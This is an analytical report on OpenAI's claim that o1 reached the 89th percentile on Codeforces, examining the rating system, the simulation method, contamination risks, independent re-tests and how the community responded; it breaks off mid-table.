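# OpenAI's claim that o1 ranks in the 89th percentile on Codeforces

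## What did OpenAI claim, and what does the 89th percentile on Codeforces mean?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Near the top of the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI claimed that o1 "ranks in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions (Codeforces)". Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and gives each contestant a rating, similar to a chess rating. OpenAI estimated o1's rating at 1673 by simulating past contests. People have since cited the percentile as proof that o1 could code at an elite level. Whether it supports that conclusion depends first on what a Codeforces rating measures and who makes up the 89% below.

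### How Codeforces scores and rates people

A Codeforces contest, or round, usually lasts two to three hours. Contestants receive a set of problems, lettered from A in order of increasing difficulty. Each problem defines a small, exact task, and the contestant must write a program that gives the right output on every hidden test within fixed limits on running time and memory. The programs are short. The hard part is finding a method that is both correct and fast enough, so a round is more like a mathematics competition than a day's work at a software company.

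Contestants earn points for each problem they solve, and harder problems are worth more. Each problem's value falls during the round, so in a standard round a contestant who solves one in the closing minutes gets little more than half of its initial value. Each wrong submission before the correct one deducts more points, normally 50. During the round, contestants see only how their programs do on the pre-tests, which are a subset of the full tests. The site runs the full tests afterwards, and a program that passed the pre-tests can still fail. The site then ranks contestants by their total points.

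The ranking feeds the rating. Contestants who finish higher than their current rating predicted gain rating points, and those who finish lower lose some. As with the Elo ratings of chess, a single number means little and the gap between two numbers means a good deal. In the usual Elo form, the probability that contestant A finishes above contestant B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give even chances, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

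Codeforces gives each rating range a title, starting with Newbie for ratings below 1200. The next titles are Pupil (from 1200), Specialist (1400), Expert (1600), Candidate Master (1900) and Master (2100), followed by several higher ones up to Legendary Grandmaster (3000). The rating also determines which contests count for each contestant. Division 1 rounds are generally for contestants rated 1900 or above. Division 2 rounds have easier problems and are for contestants below 1900, and combined rounds are for both groups. A person with o1's rating of 1673 would be an Expert and compete in Division 2.

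### Four models and four ratings

OpenAI's launch chart gave ratings for four models, and a good part of the later confusion came from mixing them up.

| Model | Estimated Codeforces rating | Percentile | Status on 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | Already in public use |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | Released that day |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | Not released |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd | Not released |

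GPT-4o was OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time and lacked the extended reasoning of the other three. o1-preview was an early version of o1. o1-ioi was o1 after further training on programming, and OpenAI had entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for secondary-school programmers.

So the model at the 89th percentile was not the one the public got. OpenAI explained that it was still working to make o1 as easy to use as its existing models, and released o1-preview in the meantime. Their ratings were 415 points apart, so by the Elo formula o1 would finish ahead of o1-preview in about eleven contests out of twelve. On the same day, though, paying users got a smaller and cheaper model, o1-mini, with a rating close to o1's. OpenAI (2024) reported its rating as 1650 on a separate launch page. When sberens, a Codeforces user, posted the news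 on the site, someone replied to explain which model had which rating and called the naming confusing, since one would expect a "preview" to be stronger than a "mini".

Further down the main launch page, OpenAI also wrote of a model "performing better than 93% of competitors". That model is o1-ioi, which OpenAI described in the same sentence as far exceeding o1. The figure is easy to misattribute when skimming, and several readers mistook it for o1's.

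In February 2025, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* repeated the 1673 rating and the 89th percentile, and called the result a new milestone for AI in competitive programming. The paper puts AlphaCode 2, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, at the 85th percentile, so the gain in rank was a modest four percentile points. The method changed more. The AlphaCode systems generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem and picked ten using a hand-designed procedure, whereas o1 was a general reasoning model.

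### The 89th percentile of whom?

The 89th percentile means that o1's rating was higher than those of 89% of some group, not that it solved 89% of the problems. The figure's meaning therefore depends on who is in the group. At launch, OpenAI described the group as "human competitors", which could include anyone from people who had entered one contest to regular participants. Codeforces did not display percentiles that OpenAI could have used. A user named adityachk2002 asked the site to add them, complaining of having to click through thousands of pages of the ratings list to find a rank. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI compared o3, the successor to o1, with active participants on the site's global leaderboard. The o1 percentile most likely refers to the same group, though OpenAI does not state this in the paper.

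A Codeforces user called 123gjweq2 collected the 2024 ratings of all 89,352 people who had competed in the previous six months and in at least six contests overall. The median rating was 1143, the mean 1205 and the standard deviation 378. A rating of 1900 was at the 94th percentile and one of 2400 at the 99.2nd. Of these people, 55% were "gray", the site's colour for Newbies.

With those figures anyone can check OpenAI's percentile. The distance of o1 from the mean, in standard deviations, is

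(1673 − 1205) / 378 ≈ 1.24

and on a normal curve 89% of the population lies below that point.

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Codeforces ratings do not follow a normal curve. They cluster at the low end and have a long tail at the top, which is why the mean is above the median. A normal curve would put the median user at the 43rd percentile instead of the 50th, and a rating of 1900 at nearly the 97th instead of the 94th. The estimate changes from too low to too high between those two ratings, so it is about right somewhere in between, and 1673 happens to lie in that range.

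A rougher check doesn't need the curve. One commenter under the 2024 figures added that 75% of users were in the two lowest colours, meaning below 1400. There are fewer users at higher ratings, so the true percentile of 1673 must lie above a straight line from the 75th percentile at 1400 to the 94th at 1900, which gives about 85. It must also lie below the line through the figures for 1900 and 2400, extended down to 1673, which gives about 92. OpenAI's 89 is between these bounds. So if the company did measure o1 against active contestants, its arithmetic holds up, and about 9,800 of the 89,352 people would still have had a higher rating than o1.

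The o1-mini page fits less well. It puts a rating of 1650 at "approximately the 86th percentile of programmers who compete on the Codeforces platform". o1's rating is only 23 points higher, which in that part of the scale should be worth about one percentile point, not three. Rounding could account for some of the difference. Older figures don't explain it either. In May 2021, among roughly 100,000 people who had competed in the previous six months, a rating of 1564 was at the 86th percentile and one of 1804 at the 93rd, which puts both models at 88 or 89. Perhaps somebody looked up o1-mini in a table that gives a single percentile for the whole Expert band, counted from its lower edge, but that is a guess. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the two pages, published on the same day, did not calculate percentiles on the same basis, and that the last digit of "89th" is unreliable.

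The choice of group could change the percentile by more than that. The six-contest requirement matters because Codeforces starts newcomers with low ratings and brings them up to their real level over their first several rounds. Without the requirement, many people with artificially low ratings would be added to the bottom of the list, raising everyone else's percentile. If the group included only people who compete in Division 1, a contestant rated 1673 would be near the very bottom.

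### Expert, but elite?

"Expert" is the fourth title from the bottom on Codeforces, but it is a respectable one. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 1673 would beat the median active user about 95 times in 100, and most people who take up competitive programming never reach that level. It is still well short of "elite", a level better represented by contestants at the IOI, whom their countries select for this kind of skill.

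Arpa, another Codeforces user, matched the results of the 2024 IOI with the contestants' Codeforces ratings:

| Medal | Lowest rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 2029 | 2469 |
| Silver | 1501 | 2274 |
| Bronze | 1637 | 2082 |

The median bronze medallist was thus rated 409 points above o1. If the formula holds across that gap, o1 would finish ahead of the median bronze medallist in about one contest in twelve, and ahead of the median gold medallist in about one in a hundred. The medallists are teenagers, but they are among the best in the world at competitive programming.

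The column of lowest ratings is more favourable to o1, since at least one silver and one bronze medallist had ratings below 1673. Commenters under Arpa's post doubted that those ratings reflected the medallists' true strength, because a strong programmer who has entered only a few Codeforces rounds can be rated far too low. The two contests also test somewhat different skills. IOI contestants have five hours per session, earn partial credit and can resubmit without penalty, and one participant described doing very well there while losing points on Codeforces to silly mistakes and time pressure. Still, Arpa found a correlation of −0.83 between rating and final place (higher-rated contestants tended to place better), so the medians are a reasonable guide. The result of OpenAI's own IOI entry is consistent with them, since o1-ioi, rated 1807, finished at the 49th percentile.

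It is harder to say how o1 compared with programmers in general, because Codeforces regulars are not a representative sample of them. Many are students, all of them chose to enter timed contests, and most professional programmers have no rating. On contest problems, o1 might well have ranked higher among all programmers than among people who practise for contests. But a rating covers only short, self-contained tasks that are checked automatically, so it is poor evidence of ability in the rest of a programmer's job, such as understanding a large codebase written by other people or working out what a customer wants.

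### How people took the news

Some early reports made o1 look stronger by crediting it with other models' results. On 13 September di_z (2024), in *How to save Codeforces from AI-assisted cheating*, wrote that OpenAI's new model had a rating of 1800 or more and that this threatened the existence of online contest communities. That rating belonged to o1-ioi, which nobody outside OpenAI could use. The Decoder, a news site about AI, made the same mistake when it reported that o1 had reached 1807 and outperformed 93% of human participants. It also reported that o1 had come close to "Master" level in a live competition, but that result apparently came from o1-mini. In a post reproduced on the web page *OpenAI o1 Performace*, Mark Chen of OpenAI described a contestant who had used o1-mini in a live round and performed at near-master level.

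Other accounts praised the model's programming without giving the figures. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, an entry on the reference site Longterm Wiki, lists Codeforces among the tests on which o1 "achieves expert-level performance". This is literally correct because "Expert" is the Codeforces title for o1's rating, but that makes the phrase easier to misread. The programmer George Hotz went further, calling o1-preview "the first model that's capable of programming (at all)" in a post quoted by The Decoder. He supported this with an estimate of the model's IQ rather than its Codeforces rating, which was at the 62nd percentile.

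Codeforces users, who knew what the ratings meant, were still impressed. One user commenting on sberens's post had not expected such a result within four years, and another guessed that a rating of 1600 was "not so special anymore". Some were more impressed by o1-ioi's IOI score under a relaxed submission limit, which would have earned a gold medal, than by 1800 on Codeforces. Others immediately raised the issue of cheating, because a tool at this level could raise a weak contestant's rating by hundreds of points and o1-mini was already on sale.

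Codeforces restricted the use of AI within two days. In *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024), published on 14 September, its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, wrote that neural networks had until recently struggled with the simplest contest tasks and were now "reaching new heights that cannot be overlooked". Contestants may not give an AI system all or part of a problem to get code or a description of the solution, or ask it to fix a program that the site has rejected. They may still use AI to translate a problem statement, complete syntax or write routine code for input and output. The rule applies only to live contests, so people may still practise with any tools they like. Mirzayanov proposed to catch offenders by continuing to compare contestants' programs for matches. He conceded in a reply that the site cannot fully enforce its rules online, just as it cannot tell whether a contestant is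 secretly a team.

Saini (2024), in *AI-written Code Banned from Codeforces*, linked the rule to o1's results. The timing makes that plausible, although Mirzayanov named only families of models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. Chen, speaking for OpenAI, agreed with the restriction. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, already limited AI use in some of its contests. Its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* extended those limits to another series, under rules dated 3 October 2025 that forbid all generative AI except for translating the problems.

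Interpreting o1's rating of 1673 requires knowing exactly how OpenAI arrived at it, though contest organisers could respond to o1 without that knowledge. Three months after the launch, raoxj (2024) still complained in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that OpenAI had published very little of its method.

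## How were the contests simulated and the rating worked out?

At launch, OpenAI described its method in two sentences, saying that it had simulated contests hosted by Codeforces and that its evaluations "closely matched competition rules and allowed for 10 submissions". In a simulated contest, a model attempts the problems from a past round, and the testers rank its score against those of the humans who took part. Both sentences appear in a paragraph about o1-ioi, though the chart beside them includes o1. In a general note elsewhere on the page, OpenAI said it ran o1 at the maximal setting for test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering a problem.

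OpenAI described the procedure five months later in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. Most of the detail is in an appendix that focuses on o3. The section on o1 cites that appendix for the rating calculation, so OpenAI probably calculated o1's rating the same way, but it explicitly states only some of the steps for o1.

| Step | OpenAI's rule | Stated for o1? |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | Division 1 rounds from December 2023 and 2024 | Yes, but the list of twelve contests appears only with o3's results |
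| Grading | Full tests, with limits on time and memory | Yes |
| Attempts | Ten submissions per problem, of which one must pass | The number ten, at launch; the rest is inferred |
| Speed | The median score of humans who solved the problem with as many failures | Inferred |
| Rating | The rating that best fits the model's places among the humans | Inferred |

### The choice of contests

The appendix lists twelve contests, with 102 problems in total, held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024. OpenAI calls them Division 1 contests, but eight were combined rounds open to everybody and only four were for Division 1 alone. OpenAI excluded one other contest because it had an interactive problem, which was inconvenient to grade. In such problems, the contestant's program has to exchange messages with the judge's program. Otherwise, OpenAI used every Division 1 problem from after the training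 cut-off "to which we had access at the time". The list may therefore be incomplete, and it has no contests between 6 January and March 2024. OpenAI also checked the problems for contamination.

It is less certain that o1's rating comes from these twelve contests. The paper gives GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and o1-ioi exactly the same ratings as at launch, so OpenAI almost certainly did not run the models again. If o1 was tested on all twelve contests, OpenAI must have assembled the set by 12 September 2024, thirteen days after the last contest, which is little time but possible.

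The appendix gives another reason for doubt. During training, OpenAI used a validation set of mostly Division 2 problems, and it built the Division 1 set when results on the first set were very strong. Such strong results fit o3 better than o1, whose rating was at Division 2 level. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later tested o1-mini, which OpenAI had rated at 1650, and got 1541 in Division 2 rounds but 1197 in combined rounds. OpenAI's figure therefore seems more likely to come from an easier set. This is weak evidence because the test conditions differed from OpenAI's, and OpenAI's direct statement that it tested o1 on Division 1 contests probably deserves more weight. Still, nobody outside the company can confirm which contests produced o1's 1673 rating.

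### Grading and the ten submissions

OpenAI ran each program on the full tests, within limits on time and memory. Full tests matter because a wrong program can easily pass a weak set. Quan and colleagues point out that the tests researchers generate themselves often miss errors that the official ones would catch. They also estimate that about 30% of problems have more than one correct output and need a special program to check the answer. To check that its own grader agreed with the official one, OpenAI submitted some solutions for the hardest problems to Codeforces by hand.

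The limit of ten submissions per problem did not in itself favor the model, because humans may submit as often as they like and lose points for failures only if they eventually solve the problem. The model did have an advantage when a program passed the pre-tests but failed the full tests. A human has normally moved on to the next problem by then and loses the points for the earlier one. For the model, OpenAI counted such a program as one more failure and went on to the next of the ten submissions. On the other hand, OpenAI calls the submissions independent, which suggests that the model did not see why one had failed before making the next, whereas a human sees the verdict and can fix the mistake.

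OpenAI acknowledges the difference over pre-tests and explains that it did not know which tests were pre-tests. It argues that the effect is small, because pre-tests in Division 1 are usually strong and its model seldom failed before passing. Codeforces users broadly agree that these pre-tests are usually strong. In a tutorial on the site's scoring, djm03178 wrote that most programs that pass the pre-tests now pass the full tests too, though there are exceptions. One bad exception was Codeforces Round 631 in 2020, where, by one contestant's count, 110 of the 451 people who had apparently solved a Division 1 problem failed the full tests.

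The second half of OpenAI's argument relies on o3's results and may not apply to o1. According to the appendix, o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, 62 of them with its first submission. But o3 used a learned scoring function to pick its submissions from 1,162 candidates. On one problem, only six of those candidates were correct, and o3's first submission still passed. OpenAI reports no such selection for o1. If o1 submitted the first ten programs it wrote, it probably failed more often than o3 before passing and therefore gained more from the lenient rule.

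o1's rating was probably also lower because its programs weren't first tested on the few public examples that come with each problem, as a sensible contestant would do. When OpenAI added a filter that discarded o1-ioi's programs if they failed these public tests, its rating rose from 1807 to 2092. The launch figure for o1-ioi therefore came from unfiltered submissions, and o1's probably did too.

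### Credit for speed

A model can work on every problem at once, while a human has to take them one at a time. Since a problem loses value every minute, this would give the model a large advantage. In djm03178's account of the scoring, a contestant who solves a problem with initial value x in minute t of a round lasting d minutes, after w failures, gets

max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / (250d)⌋ − 50w)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. In a two-hour round, a 1000-point problem thus loses 4 points a minute. A machine that solved it immediately would get 1000 points, and a human who solved it after an hour would get 760.

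Submission speed can change a rating substantially. A programmer reconstructed AlphaCode 2's results from its public submissions and found one round in which it performed at a level of 2196. Everybody down to a rating of about 1640 had solved the same problems, and nearly all of the difference came from speed.

For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts, regardless of how fast o3 had been. If the median human in that group took an hour on the 1000-point problem, o3 got 760 points for it. OpenAI reports that using o3's actual thinking time, on a large enough cluster of computers, would have produced a higher rating.

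The rule is reasonable, but it does not remove the whole advantage. The contestants who solve hard problems are mostly strong ones, who get through the easy problems quickly and reach the hard ones early. A model rated around 1700 that solves a hard problem gets credit for their speed, though a human at its level would probably have finished much later, if at all. The rule also depends on having enough humans with the same number of failures. o3 solved one problem rated 2600 after eight failures, and OpenAI does not explain what it does when few or no humans match. Quan and colleagues applied no time penalty, on the grounds that models answer within the first minute.

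The simulation still differed from a live round, where contestants can "hack" each other's programs by finding an input that breaks them. A hack earns 100 points if it works and loses 50 if it doesn't, but a model in a simulation can't gain or lose points this way. The bigger drawback of staying out of live rounds is that OpenAI graded o1's submissions in private, so there is no public record of them as there would be for a live contestant. The Codeforces restriction on AI does not explain why OpenAI stayed out, because it came two days after the launch.

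### From places to a rating

OpenAI used the model's score in each contest to work out where it would have placed among the human contestants. It then looked for the rating that made those places most probable, given the humans' ratings. This calculation uses the Elo formula for the probability that one contestant finishes above another.

The version of that formula printed in OpenAI's paper lacks the "1 +" in the denominator, which must be a misprint. Without the "1 +", two equally rated contestants would each be certain to beat the other, and a lead of 400 points would give a "probability" of 10. The printed formula gives the odds of winning, not the probability. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) gives the stronger contestant a probability of winning of about 0.75 when the gap is 200 points and about 0.9 when it is 400, close to the standard formula's 0.76 and 0.91.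 OpenAI also reports that its method recovered the known ratings of human contestants, which it could not have done with the formula as printed.

For a contestant rated 1673 against one rated 1900, the formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(227 / 400)) ≈ 0.21

so the weaker of the two would finish ahead about 21% of the time.

OpenAI does not spell out how it turned places into a rating, but the natural way is to treat each contest as a set of separate matches between the model and each human. Suppose the model finishes second in a contest with three humans, rated 1400, 1700 and 2000, so that it wins two matches and loses one. Its most probable rating is the one at which the expected number of humans ahead of it equals the actual number, which is one. At a rating of 1875, the three humans' chances of finishing ahead of the model are about 6%, 27% and 67% respectively. These add up to 1, so the model's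 rating is about 1875, whichever human won the contest.

A single contest may not give a finite rating. If the model came first, a higher rating would always make that result more probable, so the estimate would rise without limit, and if it came last, the estimate would fall without limit. OpenAI avoids this by fitting one rating to all the contests together, and it averages over them so that those with the most participants do not dominate.

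The four Division 1-only rounds are the awkward part of this calculation for o1. A human rated 1673 could not have entered them as a rated contestant, since Codeforces starts that division at 1900. Even if every contestant were rated exactly 1900, o1 would on average finish ahead of only about a fifth of them, and real Division 1 fields are much stronger.

A rating estimated from a rank so near the bottom of the table depends on very few problems. Codeforces also rates problems, and a contestant has an even chance of solving one that matches their own rating. In the last of the twelve contests, the two easiest problems are rated 1700 and 1800, and the next is rated 2300. A contestant at o1's level would solve none of them at least a third of the time. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that another model's rating for one Division 1 round differed by 1,348 points between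 a run in which it solved one problem and a run in which it solved none. Quan and colleagues dropped Division 1 rounds because most models struggled with even the simplest problems in them.

The eight combined rounds are more informative. Most of them start with problems rated 800 and include contestants of every level, so a model rated 1673 has plenty of people above and below it. If o1 faced the full list, these rounds probably affected its rating most.

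### Earlier simulations

Other developers had rated models this way before. DeepMind (2022) tested the original AlphaCode on ten recent Codeforces contests and estimated that it ranked within the top 54% of participants.

OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-4 in 2023. It used ten recent contests with about six problems each and gave the model ten attempts per problem. After each contest, it repeatedly applied the Elo adjustment to the same result until the rating stopped changing. This happens when the expected place equals the actual place, as in the example with three humans. OpenAI simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the ratings.

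The averaging makes GPT-4's figure hard to compare with later ones. GPT-4's average rating was 392, which is below the 5th percentile. It solved nothing in about half of the simulations, each of which counted as a rating of 0, so the other half must have averaged nearly 800. At o1's launch, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a rating of 808. If OpenAI had by then switched to fitting a single rating to all contests together, some of the apparent doubling from GPT-4 to GPT-4o may come from the change of method.

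OpenAI took the rule of ten submissions from Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the closest precedent. Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from twelve recent contests, all Division 2 or combined rounds with more than 8,000 participants each. The system solved 43% of the problems. To account for speed, Google DeepMind assumed that it worked through the problems in order of difficulty and finished the last one at the two-hour mark. On that assumption, it performed better than 85% of entrants on average.

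AlphaCode 2's 85% figure compares it with the people who entered those contests, while OpenAI most likely compared o1 with all active Codeforces users. The four-point gap between their percentiles therefore doesn't measure how much better o1 was. The programmer who reconstructed AlphaCode 2's results put its rating at about 1650, almost the same as o1's, though that estimate came mostly from easier rounds.

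The same programmer objected to the choice of contests. Eleven of the twelve were Division 2 rounds and only one was combined. The tests seemed to have taken place in October and November, yet the newest contest was from June. At least one contest in the middle of the range was missing for no obvious reason. Halfway through one of the twelve, the organisers announced that the round would not count for ratings, and many people presumably stopped trying after that.

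OpenAI says its rule was to take every accessible Division 1 problem from after the cut-off. This leaves much less room for picking favourable contests, and others can check the published list for omissions. But critics could raise their objections to AlphaCode 2 only because its submissions were public on Codeforces.

### What OpenAI has not published about o1

For o3, the appendix gives a total score for each contest and shows which problems the model solved and after how many failed attempts. Readers can compare each score with the public standings to see where o3 would have placed. OpenAI has not published o1's scores, its places or the problems it solved. Nor has OpenAI said how many programs o1 wrote for each problem, how o1 chose the ten to submit, how much computation the "maximal" setting allowed, or how long o1 took to answer. It gives no margin of error for the 1673 rating.

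## Could o1 have seen the problems, and what did independent tests find?

A simulated contest is a fair test only if the problems are new to the model, and old Codeforces problems may not be. After a round ends, the site publishes the contestants' programs and the tests, and the organisers usually post an editorial explaining the solutions. Developers train language models on much of the web, so a model may have seen the solutions before anyone tests it. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that a model's training data contains test problems or their solutions. Codeforces users raised the issue at once. Under the post by sberens, one asked whether OpenAI had kept the site's problems and solutions out of the training data, and another joked that "training on test is all you need!"

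### What happened with earlier models

The suspicion that models had already seen Codeforces problems predates o1. In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues followed this up on a large scale in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, an earlier version of which appeared as *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023). They split Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 at September 2021, the training cut-off of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, after which no material should have entered the training data. For each problem, they counted mentions on GitHub, where programmers share code, as a rough guide to how often it would have appeared in the training data.

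Before the cut-off, GPT-4 did better on problems with more mentions. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test. This association disappeared after the cut-off, which is hard to explain if the frequently mentioned problems were simply easier. The association was far stronger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. There, the odds rose by 47.8% per unit before the cut-off, and no model in the study solved any of the 73 later puzzles. Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in the problems' topics or difficulty at the cut-off, though they could not rule out some other hidden cause.

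The first reasoning models also did worse on newer problems. *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from Codeforces and AtCoder. o1-mini solved 66.7% of those from before its cut-off and 59.3% of later ones, a smaller drop than GPT-4o's, from 50.6% to 38.7%. In *LLM-ProS* (2025), o1-preview solved 25.0% of the 2017 problems from the ICPC, a university programming contest, but 7.7% of the 2024 ones. Those percentages look like three problems out of twelve and one out of thirteen, so they are weak evidence. Newer problems may also just be harder. Separating memory from reasoning is still a problem in later work. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) used problems older than its models' cut-offs, so it measured both together.

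### OpenAI's two checks

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes two safeguards. OpenAI used only contests held after the training cut-off, and it checked the training data for the test problems with an embedding search.

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity of two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

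similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing texts, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. To look for contamination, a developer computes an embedding for each test problem and each passage of training data, then inspects the passages closest to each problem. This can catch reworded or translated problems that a search for identical strings would miss.

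It can still miss solutions that people post without the problem statement, as they often do, because bare code may not closely match the English text of the problem it solves. It may also miss an older problem with the same key idea but a different story. These gaps matter because, as *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) showed, models do much better when their training data included similar solutions. Contestants also benefit from having seen similar problems, so this is hardly cheating, but it means that a new problem does not always test new thinking. Someone also has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. OpenAI has not published its threshold, which data it searched or how many near matches it found.

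The case that o1 had not seen the problems therefore rests mainly on the dates, and OpenAI itself calls the search a redundant extra check. Training data can include material from after a model's cut-off, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's included a small amount. For o1, though, the company states that the contests came after the cut-off for both pretraining (the first stage, on huge amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (the later stage, which rewards good answers).

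OpenAI's paper does not give the cut-off date. Yang and colleagues list December 2023 for o1-mini, without a day. The first test contest took place on 23 December 2023 and the second a week later. If o1 had the same cut-off and it fell at the end of the month, o1 could have seen the problems from those two contests, which make up 19 of the 102, but not those from the other ten. A second-hand date for a related model is weak evidence against OpenAI's direct statement.

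OpenAI's validation set, made up mainly of Division 2 problems, may have overlapped with its test set. Developers use validation results to choose between versions of a model, so the chosen version tends to do a little better on those problems than on new ones, even though it does not learn from them directly. Codeforces often runs a Division 1 and a Division 2 round side by side, and the easiest Division 1 problems then usually appear among the hardest in Division 2. If the validation set included the Division 2 rounds held alongside the four Division 1-only test contests, OpenAI had already used some test problems to guide the training. These would be the easier problems in those contests, which a model of o1's strength had some chance of solving. OpenAI does not say whether it excluded such overlap.

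That gap in the description is not evidence of contamination. Nobody appears to have published evidence that o1 had seen the problems behind its 1673 rating. The drops for o1-mini and o1-preview come from comparisons with older problems, which OpenAI says it left out.

### Tests of o1-mini and o1-preview

Outsiders could not test o1 itself in September 2024, so they tried o1-mini. One Codeforces user gave it five problems rated 1600, all from the summer of 2024, and it solved three on the first attempt. A contestant at that level would be expected to do about as well, though five problems is a small sample. The same user also gave o1-mini six AtCoder problems, and it solved five, but others objected that these problems came from a beginners' series full of standard tasks.

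A problem-setter reported that o1-mini failed an unpublished Division 2 problem and another by a co-author. The setter still thought OpenAI had been "true to their words" and put the model's rating just short of 1600 in Division 2. The setters tried each problem only once because OpenAI limited users to 50 queries.

Quan and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 387 problems from 54 contests held between 4 May and 4 November 2024. They allowed eight submissions per problem, and a bot submitted every program to Codeforces to be judged by the official tests. o1-mini earned a rating of 1578, at the 89.2nd percentile of their human comparison group. That percentile could be confused with OpenAI's figure for o1, but the test did not include the full o1.

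The result is mildly reassuring about contamination. Some of the contests took place after o1-mini's release, so their solutions could not have been in its training data, and nearly all the others took place well after its reported cut-off. Its rating was still only 72 points below OpenAI's 1650. However, this agreement depends on the mix of contests, since o1-mini did far better in Division 3 rounds, at 1906, than in combined ones.

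*DeepCoder* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a Codeforces rating for the full o1, as a comparison for a small open model the team had trained. They used the same 54 contests, apparently plus the three Division 1 rounds that Quan's team had dropped, and again allowed eight attempts per problem. The 17 December 2024 version of o1, set to low reasoning effort, was rated 1991, at the 96.1st percentile.

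The gap of more than 300 points doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI underrated o1. The same table gives o1-preview 1658, exactly 400 more than OpenAI did, and whatever raised that rating probably raised o1's too. The December o1 was also a later version. The easier mix of contests is one likely cause of the higher ratings. Grading may be another, since Quan's team had withheld the tool that submitted programs to Codeforces, and Luo's team may have relied on weaker tests.

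The order of the two models is reversed in the outside figures. OpenAI put o1-mini 392 points above o1-preview, but going by the two outside tests, o1-preview was 80 points ahead.

Luo's team used 123gjweq2's list of active users, on which a rating of 1658 is at the 88.5th percentile. A rating of 1673 would therefore be at about the 89th, which supports OpenAI's claim. Quan's team must have used a different group, because they put a rating of 1578 slightly above the 89th percentile.

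### The dispute over Round 1000

The lowest estimate for o1 came from Codeforces Round 1000, a Division 2 contest in early 2025 that its organisers had designed partly to defeat o1. The main problem-setter, chromate00, published a report on how o1 had done during preparation. By then the full o1 was available to the public.

o1 solved only one of the six original problems, the third. It looked odd to the setter that o1 could do the third problem and not the first, and the team looked for a replacement that would stop it. They eventually found one. They made the original third problem harder, moved it to fourth place, and o1 then failed it too. Not every change was aimed at o1. They replaced the first problem because human testers found it too hard, and another because it was very similar to an old contest task.

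A tester with more prompting experience then tried the near-final set. o1 solved the first problem, failed the second eleven times and the third four times, and failed each of the rest once or twice. chromate00 calculated from these results an expected score of 498, equivalent to solving only problem A, and a rating of 911, which was 762 points below OpenAI's figure.

Within hours a user replied that ordinary o1 had solved A, D and E at the first attempt. It had failed twice on B and three times on C, but the user soon reported solutions to both. The user estimated that solving A to E would have meant a performance rating above 2200. The setter wondered whether this was o1-pro, a more expensive version. The user said it wasn't, denied giving o1 any hints, and attributed the difference to prompting the model to think thoroughly.

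The prompt alone can't explain the different results. The setter's testers had never seen o1 think for more than two minutes, while the user's video showed it working on a problem for 7 minutes 27 seconds. A third person copied the user's prompt for problem E almost word for word, and o1 answered in under ten seconds and got it wrong. Nobody in the discussion could explain why o1 thought so much longer for one user than for another.

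Neither result is good evidence of o1's general level. The setter's team had kept looking for problems until o1 failed, so the 911 rating is based on problems picked partly because they were hard for o1. Some of the failures were also based on a single attempt, while OpenAI allowed ten. The user kept trying B and C until they worked, and reported the outcome afterwards. A fair test would have fixed the prompt, the thinking time and the number of attempts beforehand and used many rounds. The episode does show that the choice of problems and the conditions of use could move o1 from Newbie to Master on one set of problems.

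### How far the ratings move

Part of the variation is luck in which problems come up. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) reports round-by-round ratings for two models trained at Nvidia, over 51 contests from 2025. The 14-billion-parameter model got 2631 in Round 1015, a combined round, but 938 in the Division 1 edition of Round 1024, where it solved nothing in eight attempts per problem. The smaller model solved problems A to E in Round 1000, the set on which o1 had supposedly been rated only 911, but it came later than o1 and could have seen the solutions.

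Ratings from Division 1 rounds are especially volatile. In Round 1021, the larger Nvidia model solved one Division 1 problem and got a rating of 1568, while the smaller one solved none and got 982. Easy rounds limit how high a rating can go. First place in a Division 4 round counted for only 1522, so a strong model can lose rating by entering easy contests. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), o3-mini's rating also varied by type of round, from 1492 in combined rounds to 1923 in Division 3.

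Zheng and colleagues tried to measure such effects separately. They tested five models (DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini) on eight contests, two from each division, chosen from a set of 37 held in 2025. They varied the order of the submissions, compared the divisions, and ran each model three times on identical problems.

| What changed | Largest difference in rating | Model |
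|---|---|---|
| Order of right and wrong submissions | 394 | Qwen3 235B |
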